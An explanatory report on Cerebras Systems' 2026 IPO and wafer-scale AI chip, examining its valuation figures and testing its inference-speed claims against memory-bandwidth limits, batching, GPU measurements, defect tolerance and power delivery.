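# Cerebras's wafer-scale inference pitch and its challenge to Nvidia

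## What did Cerebras offer investors in May 2026?

Cerebras Systems, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California, makes the largest computer chip on the market, a single piece of silicon about the size of a dinner plate. It sells the chip for running artificial-intelligence (AI) models, either inside a finished computer or as a cloud service. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), far smaller chips that Nvidia sells in large numbers. In May 2026 Cerebras first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), and told investors that its machines answer AI requests up to 15 times faster than GPU systems.

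Cerebras offered investors 30 million new Class A shares at $185 each, according to its prospectus (2026), dated 13 May. The sale raised $5.55 billion, of which the underwriters, the banks that arranged it, kept about $130 million. The underwriters also used their option to buy another 4.5 million shares, which brought the total to 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion by the time Cerebras announced the closing on 15 May. The first press reports give the smaller sum. Cerebras earmarked about $416 million for taxes on employees' stock and the rest only for general corporate purposes. The new shareholders got almost no say in the company, because their shares carry one vote each while Class B shares carry 20, and Class B holders kept about 99.2% of the voting power.

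On 4 May Cerebras announced that it would sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125. A week later it raised the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, and then priced them above that range. People close to the sale told Shetti, Wang and Cherney of Reuters that investors had ordered more than 20 times the number of shares available.

### The first day and the valuation

Trading began on Nasdaq on 14 May under the ticker CBRS. The shares opened at $350, 89% above the offer price, reached $386 and closed at $311.07, up 68% on the day.

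Reports of Cerebras's market value after its IPO differ by tens of billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026) puts it at $67 billion at the close of trading. GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* gives about $95 billion at the same closing price, and Shetti and colleagues give $106.75 billion when trading opened. All three correctly multiply a share price by a number of shares, but they use different prices and share counts.

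| Share price | Basic count (215.1 million shares) | Fully diluted count (about 305 million shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $185, offer | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| $350, opening trade | $75.3 billion | $106.75 billion |
| $311.07, first close | $66.9 billion | $94.9 billion |

The basic count includes only issued shares, which Cerebras's prospectus put at 215.1 million after the offering, before the underwriters used their option to buy more. The fully diluted count adds shares promised but not yet issued. The largest block comes from a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, that lets OpenAI buy 33.4 million shares for a thousandth of a cent each if it meets certain conditions. Employees and others held options on another 28.4 million at an average price of $4.97. Stock awards make up most of the rest, including 9 million shares for the founders that depend on the company's market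 value.

SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) mixes the two share counts. It reports that the valuation fell by a third, from more than $100 billion early in the day to $67 billion at the close, but the share price fell only 11% from the opening trade. The rest of the drop came from switching from the diluted count to the basic one. The basic figure probably understates what investors thought the whole company was worth, since anyone with an option at $4.97 will want to use it. The diluted figure assumes that OpenAI and the founders meet all their conditions, which nobody could know in May.

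On either count, the price was high for the size of the business. Cerebras's revenue rose 76% in 2025 to $510.0 million, so the basic value at the first close was about 130 times annual sales. The company lost $145.9 million on its operations that year but reported a net profit of $237.8 million because of an accounting gain on a forward contract. Excluding that gain and stock-based pay, Cerebras calculated a loss of $75.7 million. Nicholas Smith, an analyst at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, told Shetti and colleagues that $185 had looked reasonable at 5.8 times the sales expected for 2028, but that the price after the first jump was "quite high even out to 2028".

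### How the company got there

Cerebras incorporated in April 2016, but the founders date the idea to 2015, and press accounts give either year as its founding. It first filed to go public in September 2024. That attempt was complicated by the company's dependence on G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that supplied about 85% of its 2024 revenue. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for national security risks, reviewed the partnership and eventually cleared it.

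Cerebras withdrew the filing on 3 October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors. The company said the document had become "stale" and no longer described the business, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). Nolan and Goldman (2026), in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is 'not speculative'*, instead connect the delay and withdrawal with the scrutiny of G42. The two explanations are compatible, and the new funding also allowed the company to wait. Cerebras filed again on 17 April 2026. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that it might raise up to $2.0 billion, well under half of what it raised.

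Private investors had valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in September 2025 and at about $23 billion in February 2026. At the offer price, the company was worth $56.4 billion on a fully diluted basis.

The pitch had changed too. When Cerebras announced its 2024 filing, it described itself as the builder of "a new class of AI supercomputer" and pointed to the models that customers had trained on its machines, but did not mention the speed of answers. By 2026 the pitch was almost entirely about speed. Alvaro Filpo, whose firm Fabrica Ventures invested in 2022, says in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* that the early plan of selling machines was a mistake because they were expensive, and that the company slowly moved toward selling the output of models through the cloud. Hardware still brought in 70% of revenue in 2025.

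### The terms behind the pitch

The pitch concerns inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Inference uses those weights every time a user asks a question, so the work grows as people use the model more.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. Its speed is usually given in tokens per second. A model that reasons at length before it answers may write thousands of tokens that the user never reads but still has to wait for.

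Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw graphics, but it also suits AI models, which need large amounts of the same kind of arithmetic. Cerebras compares its hardware mostly with Nvidia's B200, a package that holds two such chips side by side.

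A wafer is the thin slice of silicon on which a factory makes chips. Normally the factory prints dozens of chips on one wafer and then cuts them apart. Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as one chip, the WSE-3, which has an area of 46,225 square millimetres. The company says the largest known chip before it measured about 840 square millimetres. Each WSE-3 goes into a CS-3, a cabinet-mounted system that powers and cools it.

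SRAM is fast memory made of transistors on the processor itself. It takes up a lot of silicon per byte, so a chip of normal size has room for only a little. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory chips placed beside a GPU. It holds much more than the GPU's own SRAM, but data moves more slowly between it and the circuits that compute. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between them per second.

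### The pitch, claim by claim

The prospectus opens with a letter from the five founders, who describe two bets they made at the start. One was that AI would need its own chips, as personal computers, graphics and mobile phones had. The other was that they would have to design such a chip from first principles rather than adapt an existing design. They based both bets on the view that the hard part of graphics is doing many things in parallel, the hard part of phones is saving power, and the hard part of AI is communication, which means moving data between memory and processor and from one processor to another. They write that communication is thousands of times faster within a chip than across chips, so they set out to build the biggest chip they could.

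The founders say they won both bets. That is a generous reading of the first, since GPUs still did most of the world's AI work when they wrote. They acknowledge that few customers saw the point until inference took off in 2025, although Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022.

What investors had to believe in 2026 comes down to five claims, each of which leans on the ones before it.

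1. Users value speed. Cerebras argues partly by analogy, with broadband and with Google's finding that people search less when results arrive even slightly later. Its more direct evidence is the growth of coding tools, where a programmer sits waiting while the model plans, writes and tests. It cites a reported $2.5 billion in annualized revenue for Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2026. That figure is good evidence that people pay for AI that writes code, and says little about how much extra they would pay to get the code sooner. The same gap runs through the case that chief executive Andrew Feldman made to Nolan and Goldman. Demand is "not speculative", he argued, because OpenAI and Anthropic have more customers than computing power to serve them. A shortage of that kind helps anyone with chips to sell, fast or slow.

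2. Memory bandwidth limits speed. This is the founders' point about communication, applied to a model that must fetch its weights again for every token it writes. Cerebras calls bandwidth "a primary bottleneck in modern AI".

3. A wafer full of SRAM removes the limit. The WSE-3 carries 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second, and Cerebras puts this at 250 times the on-chip memory of the B200 package and 2,625 times its memory bandwidth. The two ratios do not compare the same things. The one for capacity sets SRAM against SRAM and leaves out the GPU's HBM; with HBM included, the B200 package holds roughly four times as much as the wafer. The one for bandwidth works out at 8 terabytes per second for the B200, which is the speed of its HBM. That is a reasonable comparison, since each machine is then reading from the memory where it keeps most of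 a model, but a reader who takes the two figures together will come away thinking that the wafer wins on both counts. The claim that the WSE-3 is 58 times larger needs similar care, because it refers to one of the two chips in the package. Against both, the wafer is about 29 times larger.

4. Answers therefore arrive up to 15 times faster than on leading GPU systems, "as benchmarked on leading open-source models". The wording gives a maximum, and a note under Cerebras's pricing announcement adds that the comparisons rest on outside benchmarks or internal tests and may vary with the workload, the configuration, the date and the model. For some "more exotic workloads" the founders claim more than 1,000 times.

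5. Leading AI companies have bought it. OpenAI signed a multi-year deal that Cerebras values at more than $20 billion, and Amazon Web Services signed a binding term sheet to put Cerebras systems in its own data centres. Large buyers with engineers of their own are better evidence than a chart in a prospectus, though OpenAI's warrant gave it a second reason to want Cerebras to do well, and as Nolan and Goldman pointed out, Cerebras had not yet recognized any revenue from the OpenAI deal when it went public.

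Cerebras also told investors that keeping data on one chip saves power, that customers avoid the work of splitting a model across many GPUs, and that many customers had trained models more than ten times faster than on GPU systems of the same generation. It cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the market for training hardware and the part of the inference market open to Cerebras would together grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029, and that inference would grow more than twice as fast as training.

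## Why does memory bandwidth limit how fast a model writes?

Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a GPU writes when it serves one request at a time. Cerebras starts its case for the wafer from this limit, but bandwidth explains much less of the wafer's 15-fold lead than the prospectus suggests, because the wafer spends almost none of its time reading memory.

A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own large tables of weights. To write a token, the chip multiplies the list of numbers that represents the latest token by the first layer's weights, passes the result to the second layer, and so on. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the chip starts again at the first layer with that token as its input.

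A GPU has to fetch the weights from HBM on every pass because its on-chip memory holds a fraction of a gigabyte, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The GPU also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed in a request. The cache avoids recomputing those results, but it grows with the length of the text.

### The bound and the prospectus's example

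A chip cannot finish a pass before it has read what the pass needs. That gives an upper limit on output speed, the number of tokens per second that one user receives:

output speed for one request ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In its prospectus, Cerebras takes a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the chip has to move 140 gigabytes for each token. One B200 package reads 8 terabytes per second from its HBM, so it could write at most about 57 tokens per second. Eight packages that each read an eighth of the weights at the same time could reach about 457. The WSE-3's SRAM, at 21 petabytes per second, would allow 150,000. (The model does not fit on one wafer. If several wafers hold successive layers and the token passes through them in turn, only one of them works on it at any moment, and the bound stays the same.)

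The prospectus reports that Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model of this size, runs at 164 tokens per second on the fastest of four GPU clouds and 2,457 on Cerebras. The GPU figure is nearly three times the limit for one B200 package in the example, so the provider probably split the model over several GPUs, used fewer bytes per weight, or generated more than one token per pass. The Cerebras figure is less than 2% of its bandwidth limit.

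The table converts the speeds into times, on the assumption that eight B200 packages produced the GPU figure and that each pass yields one token.

| | Time to read 140 GB | Time per token at the reported speed | Share spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200 packages | 2.2 milliseconds | 6.1 milliseconds | 36% |
| WSE-3 | 0.007 milliseconds | 0.41 milliseconds | under 2% |

On these assumptions, a GPU system with infinitely fast memory would still need 3.9 milliseconds per token, making it only 1.6 times faster. With four packages instead of eight, reading from memory takes up more of the total time, so the gain would be about 3.5 times. Both gains are far below 15 times, so the wafer must also be cutting the other delays. The founders' broader point about communication therefore explains the result better than the figure of 2,625 times the bandwidth.

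Cerebras's own results also suggest that memory bandwidth was not what limited its speed. At a 2024 chip conference, Cerebras (2024) showed the CS-3 running Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second. By April 2026, the same generation of system was running a model of the same size more than five times as fast. The memory had not changed, so the improvement most likely came from software. Small models also ran far below the memory-bandwidth limit. McDowell (2024), in *Cerebras Inference Service*, gives 1,800 tokens per second for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while the limit at two bytes per weight is 1.3 million tokens per second.

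### Where the rest of the time goes

A GPU spends some of its decoding time starting the work. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed decoding on four Nvidia GPUs, using three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and one request at a time. Each model fitted on a single GPU, so no chip had to wait for another. The L4, a slow and cheap GPU, ran one of the models at 81% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows. On the same model, the H100, a data-centre GPU with 11 times the bandwidth, reached 27% of its own limit and wrote tokens only about four times as fast as the L4.

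Chen blames the time spent launching kernels, the small programs that make up a pass. The CPU launches them one by one, which takes about as long whether the GPU's memory is fast or slow. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence once and had the GPU replay it. Decode became 1.26 times faster on the H100 and 1.03 times faster on the L4, which fits the explanation. But the H100 still took well over twice as long as the bound allows, so launching accounts for less than a third of the gap. Chen also used fairly ordinary software, so a commercial service would probably get closer to the bound.

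Splitting a model across GPUs adds a further delay. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of that layer's result. Several times in every layer, the GPUs have to exchange and combine their parts before any of them can continue. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that these messages are small, so the time a message takes to arrive matters more than how much data the links can carry.

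Four researchers at Nvidia put this into a formula. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate the time for a pass as

time per pass = the larger of (computing time, reading time) + exposed delay

where the exposed delay is mostly time that chips spend waiting for one another. They applied it to an idealised chip with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, half that of a B200 package. For Llama 3 70B and a short text, eight such chips could give one user at most 486 tokens per second, 32 chips about 1,200 and 128 chips about 2,100. Sixteen times the hardware buys a little over four times the speed.

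Davies and colleagues assume that chips in a large group exchange data three times per layer, at 1.5 microseconds per exchange. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it spends 360 microseconds per token waiting for these exchanges. With weights stored at one byte each, 128 chips can read them all in only about 137 microseconds. Adding chips shortens the reading time but not the waiting time. Davies and colleagues find that doubling or quadrupling today's bandwidth would help a great deal, but that further increases would help less and less unless the exchanges also got faster. These figures give upper limits on speed, since the calculation leaves out software overhead.

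Real GPUs show the same pattern. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, by a team that writes software for Cerebras hardware, reports that Llama 3 8B ran at 78 tokens per second on one A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020, and at 260 on eight. It ran slower on 16 GPUs, which no longer fitted in one server, than on eight. Cerebras now makes this argument itself in *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), which says that at small batch sizes, GPUs spend as much time communicating as computing.

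The wafer has these delays too, since its 900,000 cores also have to combine partial results, but the messages travel across silicon instead of through cables. Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, uses the same chip at twice the clock speed. Gear Live reports 129.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a rack of three wafers, or about 43 each. If reading memory takes under 2% of the time, doubling the bandwidth alone achieves almost nothing, and doubling the speed of the cores and the links between them should matter far more.

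### Arithmetic intensity and batching

Whether memory or computation limits a chip's speed depends on arithmetic intensity, which *ThAME* (2026), a proposal for a new AI chip, defines as the ratio of computations to memory access. It is usually given in operations per byte. When decoding a single request, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. If each weight takes up two bytes, the arithmetic intensity is one operation per byte.

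In prefill, the chip can read a weight once and apply it to every token of the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, that comes to about 10,000 operations per byte, so computing speed, rather than memory bandwidth, is the limit.

A chip's own ratio is the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read a byte. Davies and colleagues modelled a chip on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It does 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and reads 4 terabytes of data in that time, or about 560 operations per byte. Decode for a single user uses at most 1% of the chip's main computing circuits. The ratio of operations to bytes on Nvidia's chips has been rising for years. Ma and Patterson calculate that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at one kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

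Batching puts the idle circuits to work. The system collects requests from many users into a batch, reads each weight once and applies it to the latest token of every request. No user gets an answer sooner, but throughput, the number of tokens per second for all users together, rises almost for free. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the simplest version of the sum:

time per pass = the larger of (bytes per weight × weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × weights × batch size ÷ operations per second)

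The first term does not depend on the batch size, and the second grows with it. They are equal at a batch of

bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

Extra users add no delay until the batch reaches that size, after which everyone waits longer. For the Blackwell-like chip at one byte per weight, that size is about 280 requests.

The same calculation for the WSE-3 gives a very different answer, about six operations per byte, even at the chip's peak speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists that peak as 125 quadrillion operations per second, against a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. The peak assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, and Cerebras has not published a figure without that assumption. At two bytes per weight, a batch of six would use all of the wafer's computing power. The wafer therefore gains little from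 reading the weights once for several requests, which helps a GPU a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* describes the wafer as well suited to work with low arithmetic intensity, such as decode in small batches.

GPUs rarely get the full benefit of batching, because users share the weights but not the KV cache. For Llama 3 405B, Davies and colleagues put the cache at 15.75 gigabytes per user for a 64,000-token text. Thirty-two such users need 504 gigabytes, more than the weights take up at one byte each, and the chip has to read all of it on every pass. Even at that batch size, Davies and colleagues calculate an arithmetic intensity of only about 42 operations per byte.

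Some of the gap between 164 and 2,457 tokens per second may therefore reflect how many users GPU clouds choose to put in each batch. Larger batches earn a cloud more from its machines but slow each user's answer.

### Reading fewer bytes, or getting more from each reading

The 140-gigabyte example is for a model that uses all its weights for every token and stores each weight in two bytes. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token and store them in fewer than two bytes each.

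A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion weights, most of them stored in about half a byte each, and uses 5.1 billion per token. Writing one token therefore requires reading about 2.6 gigabytes, and a single B200 package could in principle write some 3,100 tokens per second instead of 57. In practice, the GPU clouds in the prospectus ran this model at 241 to 458 tokens per second, perhaps three times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B. Cerebras ran it at 1,735, slower than it ran Llama. GPT-OSS-120B reads about a fiftieth as many bytes per token as Llama, so it would not run more slowly if bandwidth were what limited the wafer.

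The saving also shrinks in a batch. GPT-OSS-120B has 128 experts in each layer and picks four for each token. If the picks were random, 32 requests would together use about 64% of the experts. The chip would read some 20 times as many expert weights as for one request, but use each of them fewer than twice on average. GPUs need much larger batches with such models to benefit from reusing the weights. On the wafer, all 120 billion weights have to stay in memory because any token may use any expert, and memory capacity is the wafer's scarcest resource.

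Storing weights at lower precision raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. Halving the bytes per weight doubles that limit on any chip, but only a chip already running close to it will get much faster. Chen tried this on the L4, where going from two bytes to half a byte should make decode almost four times faster. A method with kernels that suited the chip cut the time per token from 62 to 17 milliseconds. Two other common methods only cut it to 59 and 45 because their software was slow to unpack the compressed weights. For Cerebras, the main benefit of smaller weights is probably that a model fits on fewer wafers.

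Speculative decoding leaves the weights alone and gets several tokens out of one pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all together, which it can do because the drafted tokens are already there, like the tokens of a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token that it rejects and puts its own choice there. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. The bound becomes

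output speed ≤ bandwidth × tokens gained per pass ÷ bytes read per pass

If a pass yields three tokens on average, the limit for one B200 package in the 140-gigabyte example rises from 57 to 171 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent drafting. Checking the drafted tokens adds little time on a GPU when its circuits would otherwise be idle. A large batch already keeps them busy, so speculative decoding helps less there. The wafer has less spare arithmetic capacity for each byte, but it also benefits because the delays of each pass are spread over three tokens instead of one. This may partly explain how Cerebras went from 450 to 2,457 tokens per second on unchanged hardware.

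Cerebras writes in its prospectus that because each token depends on the one before, "this work cannot be parallelized", and adds in a caption that 100 words take 100 passes through the model. That is correct for one request with plain decoding. Batching lets a GPU do useful parallel work during decode, but the passes for any one user still follow each other, so the claim holds for each user. Speculative decoding does refute it, since 100 tokens may then take 40 passes, or fewer if the draft is good. Diffusion language models draft a whole text at once and then refine it. Ma and Patterson expect these models to need more computation but not more bandwidth, so if they became widely used, the argument for the wafer would be much weaker.

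### Measurements on real wafers

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research wrote their own software for Cerebras hardware and used it to compare the hardware with GPUs. Their results come closest to an outside test of the bandwidth argument.

The first study, *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared the WSE-2, the previous generation of Cerebras's chip, with a single Nvidia A100. Both chips were made with the same factory process, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The WSE-2's specified memory bandwidth was about 7,000 times the A100's. It multiplied a matrix by a vector, the operation that takes up most of decode, 606 times faster. It ran whole models 32 to 39 times faster, with Llama 3 8B running at 2,480 tokens per second against 78 on the A100.

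The researchers traced the losses in the single operation to three causes: the cores could not fully overlap reading with computing, those at the edge of the wafer had too little to do, and messages took time to cross the wafer. In whole models, each core's small memory forced the team to place layers in different regions of the wafer. Regions sat idle while they waited for each other, which cut the use of the chip by a factor of five. When the team gave decode about two and a half times as many cores, Llama 3 8B slowed from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second because messages had further to travel.

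Comparing a whole wafer with a single A100 favors the wafer. The published version of the paper, *WaferLLM* (2025), compares the wafer with groups of A100s and reports an advantage of 10 to 20 times. That is close to Cerebras's own figure of 15 times, though the paper's result is for older chips from both companies.

The second study, *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used the current WSE-3 and found a smaller lead. It compared the WSE-3 with Nvidia's H200, which is newer than the H100 and has faster memory, but is older than the B200. The GPUs ran in whichever arrangement gave one user the fastest answers.

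| Model | H200 GPUs, tokens per second per user | WSE-3, tokens per second per user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 355 | 2,163 | 6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 393 | 2,770 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 243 | 1,085 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 276 | 1,647 | 6.0 |

The wafer figures for the first two models combine measurements of their separate parts. The figures for the two larger models are projections from tests on two wafers, because the full models would need six and eight wafers. Cerebras's own software may well be faster. The prospectus figure for GPT-OSS-120B, 1,735 tokens per second, is only slightly higher than the projection, but the tests used different prompts.

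Much of this paper explains why batching is hard on a wafer. Requests in a batch finish at different times, and a GPU system fills each free place with a new request while the CPU keeps track of which request is where. A wafer has no memory that all its cores can see, and communicating with an outside processor takes about 7,000 clock cycles, longer than a step of the work itself. Earlier wafer software avoided the problem by fixing the batch in advance and running finished requests on with empty tokens. At a batch size of eight, that wasted between 45% and 68% of the computation. Mixture-of-experts models cause similar trouble because the cores a token will need aren't known in advance, and so does speculative decoding, because the number of accepted tokens varies. MeshRT handles changing batches and the choice of experts with instructions loaded onto each core beforehand.

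Even with that software, batching helped the GPUs more than the wafers. On GPT-OSS-120B, larger batches raised the wafers' projected throughput 2.7 times, from about 58,000 to 159,000 tokens per second. Throughput for a group of H200s with about the same power budget rose 25 times, from about 5,500 to 138,000, assuming that adding GPUs brings no losses. The wafers' lead in throughput shrank from more than tenfold to 1.2 times, but each wafer user still got answers about five times faster.

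The H200 GPUs were faster at prefill. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens and settings that favoured a single user, they processed 1.3 to 2.3 times as many tokens per second per user as the wafers. Cerebras, however, tells investors that its chip would be the fastest at both stages, with a wider lead in decode. Better software might close some of the gap, but the wafer's simple cores sacrifice arithmetic density for memory bandwidth, which does little to speed up prefill. In the system Cerebras plans with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's own chips will do the prefill.

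## How can an entire silicon wafer work as one chip?

No factory can make a chip the size of a dinner plate without faults. Cerebras builds the wafer out of hundreds of thousands of tiny cores so that it can switch off the faulty ones and send data around them. It also had to find ways to feed about 25 kilowatts into the thin wafer, carry the heat away and stop the silicon from cracking.

### Why factories cut wafers up

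A chip factory shines light through a mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. The machine can print at most 858 square millimetres at a time (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*), so it prints the pattern, moves along and repeats until the wafer is full. It builds up dozens of layers this way. Each copy of the finished pattern is a die, and narrow blank strips called scribe lines separate the dies. The factory tests the dies, saws the wafer apart along the scribe lines and discards the faulty pieces.

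A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a die. If defects fall at random and a single one is fatal, the yield, or share of good dies, is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance of having none. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8 cm² die, about the size of a large GPU, comes out clean 45% of the time. The WSE-3 covers 462 cm² and would collect 46 defects on average. Its chance of having none is about one in a hundred billion billion.

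That defect rate is realistic. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses the same figure for the 5-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its wafers. GPU makers also allow for defects. Nvidia's H100 has 144 cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 active, so it can still sell a die with a few faults.

### Trilogy's attempt

According to Cerebras' *What is wafer-scale integration?*, Texas Instruments and ITT tried to build wafer-scale processors in the 1970s and 1980s. The most famous attempt came from Trilogy Systems, which Gene Amdahl started in 1979. Amdahl had been the chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframe, so investors took the idea seriously.

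The Chip Letter's *Wafer Scale* describes Trilogy's chip as a square 6 centimetres on a side, with about two thirds as much logic as an IBM module of 120 chips. Trilogy expected 300 to 400 defects on each chip, or roughly ten per square centimetre, a hundred times the rate in Cerebras's example. To tolerate them, it made several copies of each small circuit and took a majority vote of their outputs, so that the good copies overrode a bad one. This works without locating the faults, but making three copies takes three times as many circuits.

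In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (Amdahl and Anderson, 2007), Amdahl recalls that Trilogy raised over $100 million. Cerebras puts the sum at over $200 million. Trilogy decided to build its own factory because its process was so unusual, and heavy rain delayed construction. Then etching fluid leaked between the layers of wiring. Amdahl estimated that fixing the leaks would take about 24 months, which was also how long the money would last. Trilogy abandoned the chip and bought a computer maker, Elxsi, in 1985.

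According to the interview, the voting scheme worked but the company ran out of time. doc.surf's *wafer scale integration*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that Amdahl concluded the idea needed a yield of 99.99%, and that this was a century away. The interview is the more direct source, though Amdahl had reasons to remember the failure kindly.

*Wafer-Level Integrated Systems* (1989) attributes the failures of wafer-scale projects to competition from ordinary chips, which kept improving quickly. Trilogy's customers could wait for the next generation of ordinary chips. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told The Next Platform that Amdahl had tried to bring a design he liked to wafer scale, while Cerebras picked a design that suited the wafer.

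### Wires across the gaps

The WSE-3 starts as a grid of 84 identical dies, 12 by 7, each about 550 square millimetres. Cerebras runs wires across the scribe lines, where a factory would normally saw the wafer apart, to join the dies into one network. A wire that leaves the right edge of one die has to meet a wire on the left edge of the next, so every die needs the same layout.

Xie and colleagues explain that this makes it hard to connect the wafer to anything else. The circuits for outside links are useful only at the rim, but because the dies are identical, Cerebras would have to put these circuits in every die. Most would sit in the middle of the wafer, taking up space and blocking the network between cores. The WSE-3 therefore exchanges only 150 gigabytes per second with the outside, which matters a great deal once a model needs several wafers.

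### Small cores and spares

Each core on the WSE-3 takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, around 1% of the area of a core on the H100. If a defect lands on a core, Cerebras loses only that core's area. Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* compares one WSE-3 with a wafer of H100-sized GPU dies at the same defect rate.

| | 72 GPU dies | One WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
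| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
| Area lost per defect | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Total area lost | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

Cerebras concludes that the GPUs lose 164 times as much silicon as its wafer. That ratio is too high because Cerebras compares unequal areas and divides the GPU die by its active cores but the wafer by all its cores. Correcting for both still leaves a ratio of about 120. Cerebras also cautions that up to half of a chip may consist of parts other than cores, which need their own protection, and that a cluster of defects could overwhelm the spares.

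With spares, a chip no longer has to be free of defects. It only has to have no more defects than it has spares. If any spare can replace any faulty core, the yield becomes

Y = the sum, for k from 0 to S, of e^(−A × D) × (A × D)^k ÷ k!

where S is the number of spares. For a wafer with 46 expected defects, 50 spares would raise the yield from practically zero to about 74%, and 70 would raise it above 99.9%. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers TSMC delivers are good enough to go into a system.

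Cerebras builds far more spares than this. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, leaving 70,000 spares for about 46 defects. On its first wafer, Cerebras gave only 1.5% of the area to spare cores and links (AIwire, 2019). The reserve is now about 7% of the cores, and Cerebras doesn't explain the increase. Distance is probably part of the reason. Messages would take too long to reach a spare on the far side of the wafer, so each region needs its own. The reserve may also cover cores that work but run too slowly.

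This large reserve undercuts Cerebras's boast that it activates 93% of its silicon, the highest share among leading AI chips. The H100 activates 92% of its cores. Small cores barely increase the usable share of the silicon, but they make it possible to leave the wafer in one piece.

When a core fails its test, Cerebras switches in a spare and changes the links around it, so that the cores still appear to software as a regular grid. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* notes that memory makers have long used the same method. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders a separate set of masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, to route around faults. Random specks fall in different places on every wafer, so a shared mask can't avoid them all. The masks probably handle faults that recur across a batch, while the adjustable links handle the rest. The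 separate masks also add a good deal to the price of a wafer.

### Power, heat and cracking

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, or about 25,000 amps. If that current came in from the edges, the wafer's thin wires would lose much of the power as heat before it reached the middle, so Cerebras feeds it in through the face of the wafer instead. Each of the 84 dies has a converter behind it, made by the power electronics company Vicor, that turns 12 volts into 1 volt. Delivering the same power at 12 volts takes a twelfth of the current. Because the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current, the wires leading to the converters lose 1/144 as much power as they would at 1 volt.

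In the CS-4, the power converters are half a millimetre from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres on a typical GPU board, according to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026). The shorter path helps Cerebras supply twice the power, which the same wafer needs to run at twice the clock speed.

All of this power becomes heat, about 50 watts per square centimetre. GPU servers often spread heat with a vapour chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which a fluid boils at the hot spots and flows back after it condenses. Xie and colleagues explain that air cooling failed because, in a chamber 21.5 centimetres wide, the fluid couldn't return fast enough and the hot parts dried out.

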